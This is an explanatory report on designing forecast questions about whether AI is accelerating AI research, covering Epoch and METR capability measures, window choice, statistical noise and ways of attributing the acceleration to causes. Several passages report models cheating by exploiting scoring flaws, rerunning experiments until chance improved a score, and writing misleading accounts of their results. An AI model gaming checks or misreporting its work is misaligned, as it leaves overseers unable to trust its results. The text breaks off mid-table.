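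Suppose AI research became ten times faster in 2029, the resulting products reached the market in 2031, and economic output grew by 35% in 2032. A question about output growth would resolve in 2033, four years after the acceleration, and forecasters could not tell from the output figures when research had sped up. If regulators had kept the products off the market, the question would resolve No even though the intelligence explosion had happened.

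## Capability indices and the choice of time window

A capability index can show an acceleration years before economic output does, because researchers can often score a model within weeks of its release. Anyone can also download the scores behind the main public index and repeat the calculation. But the acceleration factor depends on the scale, the base period and the length of the window. A forecaster has to fix all three in advance, because otherwise each side can pick the choices that favour it after seeing the scores.

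### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score close to 0% on it, and strong ones all score close to 100%. To cover a wider range, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows this formula:

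score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise in capability over time is a result rather than an assumption.

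The formula does not fix a zero or a unit, so Epoch's public index sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about 13 points a year on the public index, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast algorithms improve. They used three families of Llama models, each built with one set of methods, to isolate how much capability rises with training compute alone. After subtracting that effect from the progress of leading models, they estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The plausible range runs from no fall to fiftyfold because the result varies between families. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. A forecast that algorithmic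 progress will double its pace would therefore require a yearly gain of 16-fold on the Llama 2 estimate and 400-fold on the Llama 3.1 estimate.

To test how soon the index could reveal an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has just doubled, and the method detects every doubling. An alarm should raise that probability only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

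### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the other widely used measure. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each AI agent several times on the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is one half. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a person needs for the task, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

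The horizon has grown exponentially, so METR reports how long it takes to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed some of the doubling times:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A resolver therefore needs to measure old and new models on the same tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

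The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. So a question about the doubling time is safer than one about reaching a horizon of, say, 100 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

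### Acceleration depends on the scale

Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months:

| Year | Horizon at year's end | Hours gained | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 64 hours | 56 | 3 |
| 3 | 512 hours | 448 | 3 |

The time horizon gains eight times as many hours each year as it did the year before, but its rate of doubling stays constant. A question that asked whether it would grow "five times as fast as last year" would therefore resolve Yes every year if growth were measured in hours and No every year if it were measured in doublings.

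Epoch's index behaves much like a count of time-horizon doublings, because Ho and colleagues found that a fixed gain in capability multiplies the time horizon by a roughly fixed amount. By their formula, a one-point gain on the public index corresponds to a horizon about 17% longer, so a steady gain of 14 points a year would multiply the horizon about ninefold each year.

Percentage scores distort progress in the opposite direction. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose slope is 1, and its capability then rises by one unit a year, its next four yearly scores are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though capability is rising steadily.

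Successive doublings of an AI's time horizon are not necessarily equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that a task gets harder by the same amount each time the time it takes people doubles. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether there is another range of about equally hard tasks beyond that. If there is, a modest improvement could raise the horizon from 40 hours to 400.

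Measured growth also depends on the reliability level. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, rose only from 66 to 70 minutes.

No scale is uniquely correct, as Lewis argued, but some suit this purpose better. Recent progress is close to a straight line when measured in index points or doublings, so an acceleration factor of 1 means that the trend has continued. When progress is measured in hours, a factor of 8 could mean the same thing. A drafter should use index points or doublings and name the chosen scale in the question.

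### The base period

The 2024 speed-up affects every later ratio of growth rates. In its first analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from 8.3 index points a year to 15.5. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. In a later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI separated models by type instead of date and estimated 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

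Suppose the record score rises by 45 points in 2029. The acceleration factor depends on which past rate the question uses:

| Base period | Points a year | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, from March 2023 | 6 | 7.5 |
| All record models before April 2024 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, March 2023 to June 2026 | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | 14 | 3.2 |
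| All record models after April 2024 | 15.5 | 2.9 |

A fivefold threshold would give a Yes with the two slowest base rates and a No with the other three. A forecast about the time horizon also depends on the starting year. "Twice as fast as the trend since 2019" means a doubling time of 98 days, while "twice as fast as the trend since 2023" means about 65 days. Models released since 2024 have already improved faster than the 98-day pace.

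The choice of time window also affects forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* extrapolated the trend from 2019 to a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, then raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. According to Metavert, METR first estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 14.5 hours and corrected this in March to about 12, already half the year-end forecast.

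It is also uncertain whether progress simply changed pace in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curve shapes on four measures. On three of them, including Epoch's index and METR's horizon, the best fit gave reasoning models their own line, with a steeper slope and a one-off jump from the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

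In mid-September 2024, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the line for other models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A base period that spans the jump mixes it with the ordinary pace before and after it.

For a question written now, the best base period starts in September 2024 and ends when the question opens. Forecasters already treat the pace of progress in that period as normal, and an intelligence explosion should be much faster. The question should name the models in the base period and have the resolver recalculate their rate of progress from the same data file used for the window, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which changes old scores. In the data for its first analysis, GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro, but by September 2026 it was slightly above.

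### The length of the window

A long window can hide a short burst of progress. If progress continues at the old pace for nine months and then runs at ten times that pace for three, the average for the year is (9 × 1 + 3 × 10) / 12, or 3.25 times the old pace. A question that required a fivefold acceleration over twelve months would resolve No. The tenfold pace would have to last about 5.3 months to meet that threshold.

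The window's allowed start dates also matter. Suppose the tenfold pace lasts from October to March, with the old pace before and after. Each of the two calendar years then contains three fast months and averages 3.25 times the old pace. The twelve months from July to June contain all six fast months and average 5.5 times the old pace. A question that allowed any twelve consecutive months would therefore catch this acceleration, which a question restricted to calendar years would miss.

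A three-month window would easily detect the burst, but it would also be sensitive to single events. At 14 points a year, ordinary progress adds 3.5 points in three months. Another one-off jump of 4.7 points would bring the total to 8.2, an acceleration factor of about 2.3. Over twelve months, the same jump would produce a factor of only 1.3.

### Why short windows are noisy

Even without such a jump, chance can make a short window look fast or slow. To find the rate of progress, a resolver fits a straight line to the scores of the models released in the window. If each score differs from the true trend by a typical amount s, the standard error of the slope is:

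SE = s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here tᵢ is the release date of each model and t̄ is the average date. For N models spread evenly over a window of length T, the sum is about N × T² / 12. If companies release n models a year, then N is n × T, which gives:

SE ≈ s × √(12 / (n × T³))

Cutting the window from twelve months to three divides T by 4 and T³ by 64, which multiplies the standard error by √64, or 8. The error doubles because there are a quarter as many models, and it grows by another factor of four because they span a quarter of the time.

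The thirteen record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's September data typically differ from the trend line by about 1.2 points, and new records have recently come at about eight a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a similar pace, with the median model holding the top score for seven weeks since February 2024. With these figures, the standard error is about 1.5 points a year for a twelve-month window and 12 for a three-month one, which is almost as large as the trend.

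The public record contains swings of this size. From 5 February to 23 April 2026, the best score rose from 156.2 to 161.7, or 26 points a year. From then until mid-August it rose by only 0.8 points, or 2.5 points a year. A forecaster could report that the pace nearly doubled in the first period and collapsed in the second, though both periods are consistent with a steady trend.

If progress stayed at 14 points a year, a three-month window would still show the rate doubling about 12% of the time. A four-year question would contain sixteen such windows, and the chance that at least one showed a doubling would be almost 90%. If the threshold were a tripling instead, that chance would be about 15%. These figures are rough because they treat the errors as independent, and because record scores can only go up. For a twelve-month window, the chance of a false doubling is negligible.

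### Choosing the break after seeing the data

An analyst who chooses where the fast period begins can make noise look like acceleration. Starting from a model that happened to score low makes the line to any later model steeper. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 was about two points below the trend, and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 was about a point and a half above it. Between these two models, progress ran at 21 points a year, one and a half times the steady rate.

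Letting a computer choose the date does not remove the problem. In its first analysis, Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one that fitted best. The method that Ho and colleagues tested also estimates the date from the data, which probably contributes to its high rate of false alarms. On Anthropic's internal index, moving the break by one model more than doubled the acceleration factor. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR later measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on that index since October 2025, but the cause is uncertain.

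The simplest protection is to list the windows in advance. A question could allow only twelve-month windows that end on the last day of a quarter, with the base period fixed on the day the question opens. The drafter can then simulate several thousand histories with realistic release dates and scatter, in which progress stays at the base rate, and apply the resolution rule to each. If the question resolves Yes in more than 5% of them, the threshold is too low or the window is too short.

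A drafter who wants a shorter window can require confirmation. For example, a three-month window that passes the test might count only if the next three months pass it too. With a twofold threshold and independent errors, the chance of two false alarms in a row is about 1.5%, compared with 12% for one. The drawback is that an acceleration lasting only three months would not count.

### Ceilings, tuning and cheating

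An index cannot measure progress beyond its hardest tasks. METR marks time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks took people that long. It estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every 129 days, going from the lower limit to the upper one takes almost a year.

Leaving out the unreliable estimates would create a different error. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's fitting rule and omits models with horizons above 16 hours. That is reasonable when extrapolating an old trend, but in a question about an explosion it would remove the models that could show one.

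Epoch's index can keep adding harder benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of new ones, because few models have yet done well on them. A question could require Epoch to have at least three benchmarks on which the best model scores between 10% and 90%, and be annulled if there are fewer. Otherwise a resolver might mistake models reaching the top of the tests' range for a slowdown in AI progress.

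In November 2026 METR updated its measurements to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

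That result matters because companies can train most easily on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch notes that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which have many such tasks. High scores on them may exaggerate how useful a model is. One of the studies listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. An index built from such tests could accelerate sharply while AI's judgement about what research to do improved slowly. A drafter can reduce this risk by also requiring acceleration on a second measure, built from private tasks that include open-ended research.

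Models can also cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than a year and a half of progress, and METR considered none of the three estimates robust. A forecast question should count cheating as failure and specify who decides which runs were cheating, though a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly would then score too low.

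### Release dates and internal use

Public indices date a model by its release, although the company may have been using it for months. This delay distorts the measured rate of progress only if it changes. If the delay shrinks from six months to two over a twelve-month window, the public record for that window covers sixteen months of internal progress, and a steady pace looks a third faster than it is. If the delay grows from two months to eight, the record covers only six months of progress, and the same pace looks half as fast.

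A growing delay is more worrying, because a company whose models had begun to speed up its research might keep the best ones to itself. In early 2026, METR put the public frontier at about 12 hours and judged that companies' internal models probably reached 16 or more. At the recent doubling rate, public models would take nearly eight weeks to reach 16 hours, and longer if the internal models were further ahead.

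A question about public models can use the date when outsiders could first run the model, as long as the forecaster states whether access for selected customers counts. A question about internal progress needs the date when staff first used the model for research, which only the company can supply. METR's publication date is a poor substitute for either, because a measurement takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some important models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

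### Two readings of the same score

In spring 2026, two commentators drew different conclusions from Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. He thought this might be the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. The writer Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale, where the model scored roughly 161 and appeared to be on trend.

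Todd at first treated these as results from two different indices and suggested that Anthropic's might contain more coding tasks. One of his readers pointed out that both charts used the same underlying scores from Anthropic. Naam's conversion allowed a comparison with models from OpenAI and Google.

The comparison group may explain most of the disagreement. In Epoch's September data, Anthropic's best earlier model, Opus 4.6, scored 155.0. At 14 points a year, the rise from there to Mythos Preview's 161 would be about five months of progress in two months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March, and measured from that record, Mythos Preview added about two months of progress in one month. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors while also advancing the frontier.

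Todd also listed evidence that would help settle the matter, including whether Mythos Preview would reach an 80% time horizon of around six hours and whether the next one or two major releases would be above trend on Epoch's index. METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours, though the interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours includes six. The next two record models were above Epoch's trend line by 1.6 and 0.5 points, well within the normal scatter. By mid-August the best public score was two points below the line.

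These results support Naam's reading for the industry, but they don't settle whether Anthropic had sped up. A forecaster has to specify whether the forecast concerns the best model from any company or the progress of one named company, because catching up with the leader counts as acceleration only in the second case.

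## Experiments and accounting for causes

A resolver could not tell from Epoch's index alone whether AI had caused an acceleration, even if the index showed beyond doubt that the pace of progress had tripled in 2029. To attribute the acceleration to AI, the resolver has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Researchers have tried to estimate this using trials with programmers, tests of AI working alone, and calculations that work backwards from the overall pace.

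### Progress without the tools

How fast AI progress would be without AI tools depends on how researchers lose them. If the tools vanished overnight, work would slow sharply, because people would be out of practice and would have to maintain AI-written code that nobody knows well. Some of that slowdown would come from the disruption, so the total slowdown would exaggerate AI's contribution. A fairer comparison is with a company that worked without the tools for the whole window and had organised itself accordingly.

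The drafter must also say which AI tools the counterfactual excludes, since laboratories already used AI during any recent base period. Suppose progress would run at a pace of 1 without AI, ran at 1.2 with the tools of the base period, and runs at 2.4 with the tools of the window. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2.4 in total, but the pace has only doubled since the base period. To match the acceleration factor, researchers in the counterfactual should therefore keep the tools they had in the base period.

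AI assistants also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. A resolver who imagines those chips standing idle will overestimate AI's contribution. A reasonable rule is that the imagined company without AI assistants has the same staff and research compute, and can use the assistants' share for experiments.

Under Redwood Research's framing, AI gives a company a fourfold uplift if the company would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff have no AI but work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. This comparison shows how strong a claim "four times as productive" is. But nobody can offer a company that choice, so any answer is a manager's guess.

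### Other things that speed up progress

More compute can speed up progress in two ways. A larger training run produces a better model directly, and more compute for experiments lets the same researchers test more ideas. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored unusually well, Todd listed a larger training run as one possible reason, because the model cost about five times as much as its predecessor and so was probably about five times larger. Such a jump brings forward capabilities that would have arrived later, and a company can't keep repeating it.

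Hiring and better data are also rival causes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If a company paid thousands of specialists to write training problems, its models might improve much faster even if its researchers worked no faster.

New training methods can have the same effect. The acceleration in 2024 coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up that year, by about 40% in October. Todd suggested that such training might teach models general skills for long tasks. Scores on those tasks could then rise ever faster without AI helping in the laboratory.

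These causes are hard to separate because some algorithms work better at larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that kept the same algorithm and bought thirty times as much compute would therefore appear to have improved its algorithms fourfold.

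Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides the most direct evidence on the relative contributions of compute and algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training. This total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

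If Kaplan is right, larger training runs are a weak explanation for Anthropic's recent progress, but still a possible one. Training compute could rise ninefold, from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and stay below the ceiling he gives. His claim also covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more. Progress in algorithms doesn't have to come from AI either. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and people who can run more experiments will find more improvements with or without AI.

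Kaplan published records of pretraining loss, which could also help. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins. If loss kept falling at its old rate while a capability index rose faster than before, most of the extra gains probably came from the later stage. A resolver would then know where to look for the cause, though people or AI could have been responsible at either stage.

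### Why shares depend on the rule

Even a resolver who knew the effect of every cause could not always say what share of an acceleration was due to AI. Suppose AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast and extra compute makes it 1.33 times as fast. Together they about double the pace (1.5 × 1.33 ≈ 2). The gain is about 100% of the old pace, and it can be divided between AI and compute in several ways.

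| Rule | AI's share | Compute's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each cause alone to the old situation | 50% | 33% | 83% |
| Add AI first, then compute | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Add compute first, then AI | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Remove each cause alone from the new situation | 67% | 50% | 117% |
| Compare logarithms | 58% | 42% | 100% |

AI alone raises the pace from 1 to 1.5, which is half of the total gain. If the compute has already been added, AI raises the pace from 1.33 to 2, which is two-thirds of the gain. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so shares calculated with them add up to 100% and don't depend on whether AI or compute is added first. This makes logarithmic shares more convenient than the others, but no more correct.

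A question that required AI to account for "at least 60% of the acceleration" could therefore resolve either way on the same facts. The gap between AI's possible shares widens as accelerations get larger. If AI contributed a factor of 3 and compute a factor of 2, AI's share would be 40% when added first and 80% when added last.

A drafter can avoid most of this by asking for AI's own factor instead of its share. In the example, AI multiplies the pace by 1.5 whether it is counted before or after the compute. The order makes no difference here only because the effects multiply. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of both labour and compute, tripling one alone would achieve nothing, and tripling both would triple progress. If AI tripled the labour, its factor would be 1 if counted before the extra compute and 3 if counted after. The criterion should therefore also state the order. Counting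 AI last matches the counterfactual, because it compares the actual situation with the same situation without AI.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the present acceleration at Anthropic. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. When researchers speed up, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute. Tadepalli uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying that fraction to METR's 80% would reduce AI's share to 44%.

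Two people could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about AI's share. If the company added the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI deserves credit for both the compute and the labour. But under a rule that holds research compute fixed, AI gets credit only for the labour. Tadepalli's case also relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, so records of how much compute its researchers used would be better evidence.

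### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial comes closest to showing how work would go without AI tools. In early 2025 METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is now of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds them up.

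METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 and gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include zero.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

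This bias can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, so the true saving is 26 hours out of 100, or 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

The tasks that developers did submit had other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials of this design will be least informative when an explosion might be under way.

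METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but would make it even harder to recruit enthusiastic users of AI. A laboratory could reduce resistance to working without AI by randomly giving some teams last year's model for two weeks instead. This experiment would also suit a counterfactual in which researchers keep their old tools. But it would miss part of AI's effect, because the teams with the older model would still benefit from software that other teams had built with the newer one.

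### Tests of AI working alone

A trial with programmers measures AI as an assistant, but other experiments have tested whether AI can do the research itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

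OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous assessment. Its method slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading accounts of their results. Researchers at a laboratory that used such work would have to spend time checking it, which would reduce the uplift.

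Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not match its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. So a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle.

The comparison with SDPO is harsh on AI in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and people presumably tried many other ideas that failed and were never published. An AI that matched the average human attempt would look poor beside SDPO. A fairer test would compare AI with a group of researchers given the same baseline and budget.

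Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set less specific problems. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

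The agents did all of the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' judgement was poor, though, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had similar faults.

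Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. These biases are unlikely to explain scores this low, but they would matter if a later agent's paper came close to acceptance.

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Opus 4.8 that looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

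AI's potential contribution to an acceleration therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much does at leading laboratories. If most progress comes from such work, AI could cause a large acceleration even while it still fails to write an acceptable paper. If progress depends mainly on choosing the right questions, AI will only help carry out people's ideas faster, which can still be a substantial contribution.

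Some drafters may prefer to count who made each discovery. The contest to train a small language model, which METR included in its count of discoveries, provides a record of this kind. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes one of the contest's largest human contributions, an optimisation method called Muon, which cut the training time by 21% in October 2024. Such a record shows who found each improvement first, but not what would have happened otherwise. If a person would have found the same improvement a week later, AI deserves credit for speeding it up by only a week.

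### From overall pace to labour

A resolver can also start from the overall pace of progress and calculate how much faster researchers must be working if AI caused the speedup. Cotra (2026) did this for Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Cotra concluded that AI might be making the company's researchers ten times as fast.

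The first step is to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, they have to speed up 2.5 times to produce the same doubling. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as the likely range and widens it to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

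Kaplan's account implies a figure near the bottom of that range. If algorithms supplied nine-tenths of the old progress, algorithmic progress would need to speed up by a factor of only 2.1 to double the overall pace. The speedup attributed to AI is also smaller if AI caused only part of the doubling. If AI alone raised the overall pace by a factor of 1.5, and algorithms supplied half of the old progress, AI had to double the pace of algorithmic progress rather than triple it.

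Cotra then goes from algorithms to labour by assuming that labour and experimental compute matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so output is proportional to √labour × √compute. With compute unchanged, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives the range of 4 to 9.

Other assumptions give very different results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* uses a more general function with an extra parameter, σ (sigma), for how easily labour can replace compute. A higher σ means easier replacement, and at σ = 1 the function is the same as Cobb-Douglas.

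| Assumption | Labour needed for 2 times the algorithmic progress | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal importance, σ = 1 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour slightly more important (exponent 0.55) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Labour half as important as compute | 8 times | 27 times |
| Equal importance, σ = 2 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| Equal importance, σ = 0.5 | No finite amount is enough | Impossible |
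| Cotra's assumption, but experimental compute also doubles | 2 times | 4.5 times |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could not quite double algorithmic progress while compute stayed fixed. An observed doubling would therefore mean that the assumed σ was wrong or that extra compute contributed. The last row is a simple version of Tadepalli's objection, in which experimental compute rises to twice its expected level and halves the labour that AI has to supply.

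The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find, so that the same uplift produces less and less acceleration. Suppose research staff normally grow 2.5-fold a year and compute threefold, just enough to keep the old pace steady. At twice that pace, research inputs must grow twice as fast. If growth in staff and compute does not change, AI has to supply the difference, and under Cotra's assumption that the two are equally important, its uplift must rise by √2.5 × √3, or 2.7 times, every six months. A fourfold uplift would have to become elevenfold after half a year. Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten. If ideas are not getting harder to find, or if the acceleration has only just begun, the earlier range of 4 to 9 still applies.

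Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. But if AI is responsible, researchers at Anthropic should be working several times faster than they would without it, which other evidence can test. Cotra notes that staff informally report about a twelvefold uplift, which fits well, but METR's first trial showed that such reports can be far from the truth.

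Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, instead estimated uplift from the amount of code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor produced eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. It rises to 3.2 if AI also makes the other half 1.3 times as productive. It falls to about 2 if AI writes wordier code and helps less with the most important parts.

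Under Cotra's first two steps, with equal importance throughout, an uplift of 2.8 would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7 and overall progress by only 1.3. Several things could explain the gap between this and a doubling. Uplift may have risen steeply between spring and autumn, AI may now help with much more than code, or something other than AI may have supplied a large part of the acceleration. Outsiders do not have the records needed to decide between these explanations.

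### Records that would make attribution checkable

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes fourteen metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. Six of them would help a resolver identify causes.

| Metric | What it would help establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
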